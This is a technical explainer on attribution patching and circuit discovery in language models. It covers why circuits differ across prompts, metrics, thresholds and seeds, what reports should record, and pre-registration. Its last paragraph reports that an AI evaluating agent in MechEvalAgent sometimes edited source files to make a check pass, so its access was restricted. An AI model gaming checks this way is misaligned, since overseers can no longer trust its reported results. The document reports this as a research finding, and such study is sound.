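Two researchers can apply attribution patching to the same model and task and publish different circuits. Some of the disagreement comes from error in the linear estimate, which the corrections described so far try to reduce. The rest comes from choices about prompts, metrics and thresholds, and would remain even if every effect were measured exactly.

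To test whether the linear approximation causes a difference between circuits, a researcher can change one choice and compare the resulting circuits twice, once with estimated scores and once with exact ones. If the circuits differ only with estimated scores, the approximation is responsible. If they differ as much with exact scores, a better gradient will not make them more similar. For example, patching in the two directions gave different rankings of GPT-2's heads on IOI even with exact effects.

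### From scores to a circuit

| Step | What the researcher chooses |
|---|---|
| Build prompt pairs | Template, sample of prompts, type of corruption |
| Score each edge on each pair | Metric, patch direction, gradient method or exact patching |
| Combine the scores | Mean or median, with or without absolute values |
| Rank the edges | Signed or absolute scores |
| Cut the list | A number of edges, a minimum score, or the smallest circuit that passes a test |
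| Prune | Whether to drop edges that lie on no path from input to output |
| Evaluate | What replaces the removed activations, and which metric to use |

The linear estimate is used only in the scoring step. The next table shows how much the step after scoring can change the circuit when every effect is computed exactly.

| Edge | Effects on three prompts | Mean | Median | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
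| A | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.5, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Edge A ranks first by the mean, B by the median and C by the mean absolute value. All three rankings are reasonable, but each would give a different one-edge circuit.

Pruning can turn a small change in the ranking into a larger change in the circuit. Suppose a circuit contains the chain input → head 1 → head 2 → output, and the middle edge ranks just above the cut-off. If a new sample of prompts moves that edge below the cut-off, the other two edges no longer connect the input to the output, so pruning removes them too.

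### Corruption and metric

Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that exact patching gives different results under different corruptions. They patched groups of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. They corrupted the prompts either by replacing the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", or by adding large random noise to the embeddings of those words. With noise, the effects peaked sharply around layer 16, and the peak was two to five times as high as the one with word replacement, which hardly stood out.

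On IOI in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, word replacement detected one of the three name mover heads and neither of the two duplicate-token heads, which respond to the repeated name. Noise detected none of the name movers and one of the duplicate-token heads, and it made another head that helps identify the repeated name look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur on ordinary text, and they recommend word replacement.

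They also found that probability can miss components that work against the right answer. To see why, suppose only two names are possible and M, the logit difference, is −3 on the corrupted prompt. The right name then has a probability of 0.047. A patch that raises M by 1 increases this to 0.119, while a patch that lowers M by 1 reduces it to 0.018. Both patches change M by the same amount, but the helpful one changes the probability more than twice as much.

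*Beyond Patching* tries to avoid choosing a corruption. It collects gradients for several paraphrases of each prompt and looks for directions that the gradients share, assuming that these reflect the task and the rest reflect the wording. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the top ten heads all belonged to the known circuit. But the researcher still has to choose the paraphrases and the loss, and the paper's evaluation patches in corrupted activations. Without a matched prompt, the method also cannot directly exclude computation that the two prompts would share, such as recognising that a name should come next.

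### Resampling the prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) compares exact and estimated edge effects across individual prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation of the estimated effect was often larger than its mean.

Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10%, and getting it down to 5% takes 400 prompts. Averaging over more prompts does not remove errors that recur on every prompt.

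Méloux and colleagues then tested how this variation affects whole circuits. They used bootstrap resampling to make 100 new prompt sets and reran the discovery method on each. Each set was the same size as the original and was drawn from it at random, with repeats allowed. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. For each comparison, they measured the circuit error (the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's) and the Jaccard index between circuits.

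The averages cover Llama-3.2-1B, its instruction-tuned version and GPT-2 small. The paraphrase test did not include subject–verb agreement, a task on which the Llama circuits did badly, so the last two columns exclude that task for all three tests.

| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index | Circuit error | Jaccard index, same tasks | Circuit error, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
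| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the average circuit error was 0.66 with bootstrap resampling and 0.15 with new datasets of paraphrased prompts. This is odd, because resampling the same prompts should change the circuit less than paraphrasing them. Resampling alone is unlikely to quadruple the error, so the tests may also have differed in something else, such as the number of prompts or circuit size. The table is good evidence that circuits vary with the sample, but only weak evidence that they are robust to paraphrasing.

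The choice of method had an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of gradient method, averaging rule and replacement value. On Greater-Than, one combination gave a circuit of 10 edges and another gave 28. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their circuit errors were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19.

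Some IOI circuits in this model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on about 69% of prompts. With so few edges, replacing one edge changes the Jaccard index a lot. For example, two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 0.71. Instability in circuits that fail at the task is also weak evidence about circuits that work.

Noise corruption also requires choosing the amount of noise. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits found with different settings, the methods rarely selected the same edges, but they drew from only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges.

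### Mahale's grid

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together on IOI in GPT-2 small, using only options from published software. Mahale registered the analysis plan in August 2026, before the main run. Mahale asks whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, so a fixed program turns each circuit into a short claim about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

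One of the seven discovery objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of choices, or specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a claim. The flip rate is the chance that two of these specifications give different claims:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that give claim c. The flip rate was 73.2%, and the most common claim accounted for only 41% of specifications. The median pair of circuits had an overlap of 4%.

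To find out which choices mattered, Mahale compared only specifications that shared the same option for one choice.

| Choice held fixed | Options | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Discovery objective | 6 | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold | 3 | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Corruption | 4 | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 0.723 | 0.008 |
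| Seed | 5 | 0.731 | 0.0009 |

The result for the metric depends heavily on which specifications the threshold rule kept. The rule discarded 63–78% of specifications for three of the metrics, but only 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing the circuit does. So when Mahale holds the metric fixed, about 77% of the remaining pairs consist of two comprehensiveness circuits. Standardising on a different metric could leave a much higher or lower flip rate than 0.594.

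Mahale concludes that no single choice would solve the problem. The table shows the results of fixing ablation and corruption separately, but fixing both together might remove much more of the disagreement. Their interaction explained 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), so the effect of one depends heavily on the other.

### How circuit size affects the result

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and 60% of them had either 10 or 10,000. In about 47% of all pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so the overlap could not exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. The median overlap of 4% is therefore mostly due to these differences in size.

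Circuit size also explains much of the conflict between the two most common claims, "early layers, distributed" and "late layers, sparse", which Mahale treats as contradictory. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the model's total, led to the same claim. It must be "early layers, distributed", because no other claim about a large circuit was common enough to account for them all. A sparse circuit in the late layers could be the final steps of the same mechanism, so the two claims may be compatible.

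When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27%. Random sets of edges of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42%, so the discovered circuits were more consistent than chance. The table shows some of the sizes.

| Edges in the circuit | Number of specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
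| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The 27% average flip rate includes many very large circuits, whose claims can hardly differ. Without the circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, the flip rate for circuits of the same size is about 45%, compared with 70% for random ones. The comparison with random circuits is informative only up to about 200 edges, because a random set of 1,000 edges touches all 156 heads and MLPs and so always leads to the same claim.

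The flip rate also depends on the rules that turn circuits into claims. Moving the boundaries between size classes changed it only slightly, to between 70% and 77%, but leaving size out of the claim lowered it to 57%. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it. Every discovery method in the grid uses gradients, so the study cannot separate error in the linear estimate from the other choices.

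### Why the seed seemed not to matter

In Mahale's study, the seed only selects which prompts enter the sample, much as bootstrap resampling does. Fixing the seed reduced the flip rate by 0.0009. Yet Méloux and colleagues found that resampling the prompts for the same model and task gave circuits with an average Jaccard index of only 0.67.

Both results can be right because they measure different things. Two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges have a Jaccard index of 0.67, but they probably lie in the same layers and fall into the same size class. Mahale's rules would then assign them the same claim.

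The reduction of 0.0009 also does not measure how often changing the seed alone flips the claim. If a separate coin toss decided the claim for each specification, the flip rate would be 50%. Fixing the seed would not reduce that rate, because two specifications with the same seed would still differ in other choices and so have separate tosses. Yet changing only the seed would flip the claim half the time.

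Mahale's figure shows that researchers could use the same seed and still disagree on a claim. To measure how much the sample affects a particular published circuit, a researcher has to repeat the analysis with new samples while keeping the other choices fixed.

### The same circuit with different faithfulness scores

The same circuit can get different faithfulness scores depending on how it is tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the published IOI circuit. The original test replaced whole heads outside the circuit with their average activations, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When the new tests instead replaced individual edges, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages tended to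 lower the score, as did ignoring token positions.

The score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Scores on individual IOI prompts varied widely, and some outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit does badly on many prompts.

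The type of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a small compiled transformer that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only each token's position. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt has no effect, because the positions are the same, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation, although both measurements are exact.

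*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with how much of the model an evaluation keeps. Some evaluations keep every edge leaving a head if the circuit includes any one of them. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### Different circuits, same function

Structural disagreement would matter less if the different circuits did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. Each prompt lists unrelated words, then repeats the first five, and the model must predict the word that originally followed them. They grouped words into four bands by frequency in the training data and built a prompt set from each band, plus a mixed set. For each set, they extracted three circuits, each from a fresh sample, in five Pythia models with 70 million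 to 1.4 billion parameters.

ACDC found these circuits by pruning edges with exact patching, so the linear estimate did not affect them. Even so, circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.80 in the smallest model and only 0.39 in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, by 0.01 to 0.03.

The researchers tested whether the edges found in only one band helped specifically on that band by adding them to the edges that all the circuits shared. Accuracy on the other bands rose 81–97% as much as it did on the edges' own band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also supported the view that the circuits perform the same computation.

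To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules used different components. The tests then found differences in both structure and function.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits found with more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. A researcher who published only the common-word circuit would have a circuit that fails on many prompts with rarer words.

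Mahale argues that functional equivalence cannot explain the disagreement in the IOI grid. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on whether a prompt's answer was right or wrong, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the circuits did not perform the task. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. If the circuit only has to prefer one name to the other, as in the usual IOI test, 51% is close to guessing, and we should not expect two guessing circuits to be right on the same prompts. Circuits with 95% accuracy agree on nearly every prompt, and the low kappa means only that their few errors fall on different prompts. In the copying experiment, by contrast, every circuit in the four larger models recovered at least 80%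 of the full model's accuracy. Functional equivalence is therefore plausible for circuits that perform the task, but Mahale's grid does not test it well.

Circuits that give the same answers on every ordinary prompt can also be different explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes an OR circuit in which components A and B each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1. Keeping only A, only B or both reproduces the output when any component left out is set to 0.

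If A is set to 1 while X is 0, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components correctly predicts the result of every such intervention. Any of the three circuits is enough to predict the model's answers without interventions, but a researcher who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know about both A and B.

### Consistent circuits that are not specific

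A circuit can also be stable because it contains components that the model uses for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this with six tasks and five models. It selects the highest-scoring 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts per task, and defines the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half the prompts.

EAP-IG selected heads and MLP blocks consistently across a task's prompts. A median of 89% of each prompt's selection belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 4% for individual neurons. However, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks were not specific to the task. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points for neurons.

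Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for EAP-IG and RelP circuits on the same task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks. High overlap between repeated analyses is therefore not enough to show that a circuit explains one particular behaviour.

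### Random circuits and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability researchers need to run their analysis on something that cannot contain the mechanism, to see whether it still finds one. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

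The paper tests this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. On film reviews, probes detected positive or negative sentiment better than chance at every layer of BERT, but the results were not statistically distinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. A word's identity often reveals its part of speech, and that information can survive untrained layers. Comparing the probes only with chance would credit the trained model with information that was already in its input.

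For circuits, different baselines rule out different explanations.

| Baseline | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The same number of random edges | Any circuit of this size would do as well |
| Random components of the same types | Any similar mix of heads and MLP blocks would do as well |
| A circuit for another task | The circuit contains only general-purpose components |
| The same method on a network with random weights | The method finds equally convincing circuits in an untrained model |

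To calculate a p-value, the researcher counts how many of B baseline results are at least as good as the real one:

p = (1 + number at least as good) / (B + 1)

Every circuit in the copying experiment did better than all 100 random circuits of the same size, which gives p = 1/101, or about 0.01. This test is easy to pass, because the random edges did not have to connect to one another, and a scattered set may have no route from the input to the output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a stricter, type-matched control. Its comparison between tasks is stricter still, and the circuits of heads and MLP blocks mostly failed it.

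The random-network baseline is practical for attribution patching because each set of scores takes little computation. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048. The usual faithfulness formula is a poor measure for this comparison, though, because an untrained model will usually have almost the same logit difference on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the formula would divide by a number close to zero. The correlation between estimated and exact effects avoids that problem, but it measures the accuracy of the scores, and a linear estimate could be accurate even in a network that has learned nothing.

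## What a report should record

A reader of a published circuit needs enough detail to rerun the analysis, and evidence on whether the result depends on one sample, one threshold or the linear approximation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a case where such information was missing. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly correct, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

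### Model and prompts

| Field | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model name, revision and loading options | Developers can change the files behind a name. Some libraries also rewrite the weights on loading, which keeps the output the same but alters the activations |
| Software versions | Default settings change between versions |
| Numerical precision | Rounding can hide small effects |
| Every prompt pair, as text and as tokens | Patching matches activations by token position |
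| Exclusions, with counts and reasons | The circuit describes only the prompts that remain |
| Discovery set and evaluation set | A circuit can fit the particular prompts that the researcher used to find it |

Numerical precision matters most for exact patching, which subtracts one output from another. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a patch raises a logit from 20 to 20.05, the model still outputs 20 and the measured effect is zero.

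Tokenisation often determines which prompt pairs are excluded. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library for finding, testing and using circuits. By default, CircuitKIT drops any pair whose clean and corrupted prompts have different numbers of tokens, because subtracting their activations position by position would compare unrelated words. In a test on harmful and harmless requests, this removed 69 of 334 pairs. If the removed pairs differ systematically from the rest, the resulting circuit may differ from the one that the full set would give.

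Two sets of IOI prompts can share every template even if they have no sentence in common, so the report should record whether the evaluation set uses new templates and names or only new combinations of the old ones.

### The estimate

| Field | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Component, and where the code reads its activation | The same neuron can have a good estimate at its output and a poor one at its input |
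| Patch direction, in words | Each direction can miss components that the other finds |
| Linearisation point | The slope may be flat on one run and steep on the other |
| Metric formula, answer tokens and position | A different metric can reorder the components |
| Interpolation: what moves, how many points and where they lie | Blending prompts and moving one activation estimate different quantities |
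| Modified gradient rules | Freezing attention weights, for example, sets every query and key score to zero |
| Sign convention | A positive score can mean that a component helps, or that corrupting it raises M |
| Order of summing, averaging and taking absolute values | Effects that cancel under one order add up under another |

Symbols alone can leave the patch direction unclear. Lan and colleagues write the patched run as the model on the corrupted prompt "with a-clean → a-corr". If the arrow meant that the corrupted activation replaces the clean one, the patch would change nothing, because the run is already corrupted. They say the patch restores performance, so they must mean that the clean activation replaces the corrupted one.

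One formula can settle the order of operations. For example,

score = (1/N) · Σᵢ |Σₚ ∇Mᵢ(aₚ) · δₚ|

adds up a component's estimates over token positions p, takes the absolute value, then averages over N prompts. Moving the absolute-value bars outside the first sum would let prompts cancel. Moving them inside the second would stop positions from cancelling.

### The selection

| Field | Why a reader needs it |
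|---|---|
| Threshold rule | A fixed number of edges and a minimum score can select different circuits |
| When the researcher chose it | A threshold chosen after seeing the results can favour a convenient circuit |
| Components kept, out of how many | A large circuit is faithful more easily than a small one |
| Pruning, with sizes before and after | Losing one edge can remove a whole chain |
| Results at nearby thresholds | A small change in size may add or remove the behaviour |
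| Settings tried and abandoned | The published setting may be the best of many |

The scores on either side of the cut-off are also useful to report. If the last edge in the circuit scores 0.0101 and the first edge outside it scores 0.0100, the difference is too small to justify treating one as part of the mechanism and the other as irrelevant.

### Choosing the settings in advance

Pre-registration gives evidence of when a researcher made each choice. The researcher publishes the analysis plan before the main run, then reports any departures from it.

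In a study of IOI circuits, for example, Mahale stored the plan as a tagged, timestamped commit in a public code repository and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. The plan set numerical thresholds for the main hypotheses. A separate append-only file lists every deviation with its date and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result. When one discovery objective crashed in all 220 of its configurations, Mahale reported the failure and did not repair the library. One script recomputes the headline numbers from the raw results, and another checks every number in the manuscript.

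Pre-registering a poor analysis does not make it informative. Mahale planned to test whether circuits' written descriptions disagree more often than their answers on individual prompts. The difference was 0.334, well above the planned threshold of 0.10. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the difference fell below the threshold at six of ten sizes and was negative at five. Mahale published both results. The planned result alone would have misled readers.

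Exploratory work can't follow a complete plan because the researcher doesn't yet know which components or metrics will matter. A practical compromise is to explore on one set of prompts, write down the final settings, and run the analysis once with those settings on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

### What a seed controls

A seed is the starting value for a program's random number generator. A report that gives a seed, such as 42, should also state what the program draws at random.

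| The seed controls | Changing it tests |
|---|---|
| Which prompts enter the sample | Whether the circuit depends on those prompts |
| Noise or replacement names in the corrupted prompts | Whether the circuit depends on that particular corruption |
| Bootstrap resampling | How much the circuit varies when prompts from the existing set drop out or repeat |
| Which components the researcher checks at random | Whether the measured error is typical |
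| The model's starting weights and training order | Whether a separately trained model develops the same mechanism |

Once the prompts and corruptions are fixed, attribution patching involves no further random choices, so rerunning it with the same seed should give the same circuit, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The circuits from one hundred such reruns would have a pairwise Jaccard index of about 1, even if a new sample of prompts would replace half the edges. A fixed seed makes an analysis repeatable but gives no evidence that the circuit is stable.

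Programs often set one seed for everything, so changing it changes both the prompts and the corruption noise. If the circuit then changes, the researcher can't tell which of the two caused it. Separate seeds let the researcher vary one at a time.

A label such as "layer 4, head 11" identifies a head in one trained model, and resampling prompts cannot show whether a model trained from a different seed has an equivalent head. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, searched nine training seeds of each of four Pythia sizes for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared at similar points in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their positions in the network varied more. Trott also points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary.

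### A provisional standard for stability

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean pairwise Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Below that, they recommend a warning about the circuit's structure. They describe these numbers as tentative and say a principled threshold needs wider discussion. In their own experiments, the mean index under bootstrap resampling was 0.56. They also ask researchers to report how much the circuit error varies, because two circuits can share most of their edges and still behave differently.

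A single threshold cannot suit every circuit size. If two random circuits each keep a share q of the model's components, their expected Jaccard index is approximately

J = q / (2 − q)

A report that compares two circuits by their Jaccard index should also give the index expected for two random circuits of the same size. That value is 0.54 when each circuit keeps 70% of the components, 0.18 when each keeps 30%, and 0.003 when each keeps 200 of GPT-2's 32,491 edges. An index of 0.8 is therefore far stronger evidence of agreement between the 200-edge circuits than between circuits that keep 70% of the components.

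One hundred resamples produce 4,950 pairs of circuits, but the pairs are not independent, because each circuit appears in 99 of them. To compute a confidence interval for the mean, the researcher should resample whole circuits rather than pairs. Mahale does the same for analysis settings.

If the final score is an average over prompts, the researcher can save each prompt's scores during the first run and draw all 100 resamples from the saved rows, without computing more gradients. For 256 prompts and all of GPT-2's edges, the saved scores are 8.3 million numbers, or about 33 megabytes. This shortcut fails if one prompt's score depends on the other prompts, as it does when the replacement activation is an average over the sample. Testing each new circuit's faithfulness still requires running the model.

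### Reporting the approximation error

Stable estimates can still have a consistent error, so the report also needs to compare them with exact patching. The next table uses invented results for one layer of Gemma-2-9B and follows the sampling plan from the section on detecting errors.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Share verified | 256 of 14,336 neurons (1.8%) |
| How the researcher chose them | The 160 largest estimates, 32 suspicious neurons, and 64 at random across eight levels of the remaining ranking |
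| Error size | Median and largest \|E\| for each group, in units of M |
| Sign errors | 2 of the 40 random neurons with an exact effect above 0.001 |
| Known false negatives | One neuron that ranks 3,100th by estimate and 12th among the verified exact effects |
| Failed corrections | The one-step Hessian correction increased the median error |

The entry for sign errors should count only effects above a minimum size. An estimate of 0.00001 for an exact effect of −0.00001 has the wrong sign, but the error is too small to matter.

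Reporting counts lets readers calculate the uncertainty in an error rate. For example, two sign errors among 40 neurons is a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%. Readers can't calculate that interval from a percentage alone or from the common phrase "we verified the top components", which also gives no information about lower-ranked neurons.

A report that gives error as a percentage should also state the denominator and which components it covers. The same error on a tiny effect looks large when divided by the exact effect and small when divided by the range of all effects. A median over every head can hide large errors in the few heads that define the circuit, as it did for the second-order correction.

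A report should list known false negatives, even if the researcher adds them to the circuit, because they are evidence of errors in the ranking. It should include failed corrections for the same reason. For example, if five steps of integrated gradients change the ranking and ten change it again, a reader should not treat the ten-step result as final.

Some researchers will use the reliability score from Zhang and Wang to decide which estimates to correct. The report should then give the score's threshold, τ, and the share of components above it. Zhang and Wang prove that the error in the total of all the separate effects is at most

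τ · Σ|Δ̂ᵢ| + remainder

where the sum covers the components below the threshold, whose estimates stay uncorrected. If τ is 0.3 and the absolute values of those estimates add up to 2, they could contribute an error of 0.6. The bound concerns components patched one at a time, so it does not apply to patching them all together.

### A published GPT-2 run, with the gaps marked

Seth and colleagues tested six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, and they describe their set-up in more detail than many papers do. The table covers their EAP-IG run and uses only what the paper states, though their released scripts and configurations may resolve some of the open questions.

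| Field | Stated in the paper | Unstated or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software | GPT-2 small, CircuitKIT 1.0.0, TransformerLens 2.x | Model revision, loading options |
| Precision | float32 in a sample GPT-2 IOI run | Precision of this run |
| Prompts | 256 for discovery and 256 for evaluation, from the built-in task | Prompt list, corruption, tokenisation, exclusions, whether the two sets overlap |
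| Components | 144 heads, read at their outputs, and 12 MLP blocks | How edge formulas become node scores |
| Patch | Clean to corrupted | Sign convention |
| Metric | Logit difference | Treatment of multi-token names, if any |
| Gradients | Average over m points between corrupted and clean | Value of m, and whether the inputs or the activations move |
| Combining prompts | Not stated | Mean or sum, absolute values |
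| Selection | Sparsity 0.3 | Circuit size, when they chose the value, pruning, nearby thresholds |
| Seed | 42, with 42–44 for three data resamples | Whether it controls anything besides the sample |
| Faithfulness | 1.000 when patching the rest of the model, 0.698 when setting it to zero | Variation across prompts |
| Stability | Mean Jaccard index of 0.803 over three resamples | Confidence interval |
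| Approximation error | Not reported | All of it |

Three of these gaps affect how a reader should interpret the result.

The paper defines the estimate as the effect of moving from the clean activation to the corrupted one, but its formula multiplies the gradient by clean minus corrupted, which reverses the sign. If M is the logit difference, the formula gives positive scores to components that help, which is a sensible convention. But a researcher who implemented the definition instead and ranked components by signed score would get the list in reverse order.

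Its formula for EAP-IG also interpolates the activation at the receiving end of each edge, whereas the original method interpolates the input embeddings. The library lists the version that interpolates activations as a separate algorithm, so the run probably interpolated the input embeddings, and the formula is probably imprecise.

The circuit's size is the largest gap in the paper's reporting. On Llama-3.2-1B, a sparsity of 0.3 kept 371 of 528 components, about 70%. The same rule would keep 110 of GPT-2's 156 components and remove 46. Yet the paper's sample summary of a GPT-2 IOI run with EAP-IG gives a "circuit size" of 46. Either 46 is the number of components removed, or that run used a much smaller circuit. The run's faithfulness scores are also lower (0.970 and 0.332), which would fit a smaller circuit but could also come from different prompts or a different replacement for the removed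 components.

If the main run kept 110 components, a perfect patching score is weak evidence, because most of the model was still working normally. All three gradient methods in the comparison scored 1.000 on this test, but their scores ranged from 0.217 to 0.883 when the other components were set to zero. The stability figure of 0.803 also has a higher chance baseline at this size, since random sets of 110 components would have a Jaccard index of about 0.54, compared with 0.17 for sets of 46. The figure is just above the suggested threshold, but it comes from three resamples instead of 100.

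The unreported approximation error would be easy to measure here. Patching all 156 components exactly on 256 short prompts takes 39,936 forward passes, about ten times the computation of EAP-IG with five blends. With so few components, exact patching could replace the estimate.

### Protocols, checklists and running the code

CircuitKIT saves part of the record automatically. It stores the model, task, algorithm, component type and discovery settings with each set of scores, and can rerun the whole analysis from one configuration file. By default, it also doesn't cut off negative faithfulness scores at zero. Doing so would have hidden a result in one Llama experiment, where the circuit on its own scored −0.35, which means that it did worse than the full model on corrupted prompts.

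A configuration file covers only the settings that someone writes into it. The paper's example gives the sparsity and the number of prompts but not the seed, the model revision or the number of interpolation points. The software fills in defaults for the rest, so the file is complete only if the exact software version is recorded with it. It is better to save every setting after the program has filled in its defaults.

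The paper checklist of NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, is much broader. Authors must say whether they disclose everything necessary to reproduce their main results, whether they release code and data, and whether their claims match the evidence. The conference rejects papers without the checklist, but "No" is an acceptable answer with a good reason, such as error bars that would take too much computation. Because the questions have to suit every kind of research, none covers patch directions or absolute values, and an author could honestly answer "Yes" on reproducibility but forget to report either.

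Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, go further by running the code. Their system, MechEvalAgent, evaluates interpretability research with AI coding agents. One agent checks whether the code runs and matches the plan. Another tries to reproduce the results from the plan and the code without seeing the final report, so it can't copy the published numbers. A third checks whether the findings extend to a new model or new data.

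A test of MechEvalAgent covered 30 pieces of research, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 written by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that did not match the results. The most common consistency problem was a missing measure of uncertainty. Human evaluators found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the humans had not listed.

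These figures do not mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. A single block of code that crashed or duplicated earlier work counted as a failure, even if the research agent fixed the crash in the next block. The system also ran three times, and one failure in any run counted. Some of the 51 extra issues reflect disagreements over what counts as duplicate code. Only one person, one of the paper's authors, evaluated each piece of research, so we don't know how often two evaluators would have agreed.

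The individual cases are more persuasive:

- A report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the replication got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, and the report did not mention it.
- Another project's code switched to GPT-2 Medium when the intended model failed to load. A human evaluator criticised the unexplained choice of model, but only the code revealed the reason.
- A report on IOI concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the baseline performance.
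- A human-written repository lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

A reporting table should contain the model name and the number of prompts. The program should write both to the record as it runs, because a researcher filling in the table from memory would probably get them wrong.

Rerunning the code can confirm that it produces the published numbers, but only exact patching can show whether the estimates are accurate. If a program takes absolute values at an unintended point, it will do so on every rerun and still reproduce the published circuit perfectly. In early tests, the evaluating agent also sometimes edited the source files to make a check pass, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

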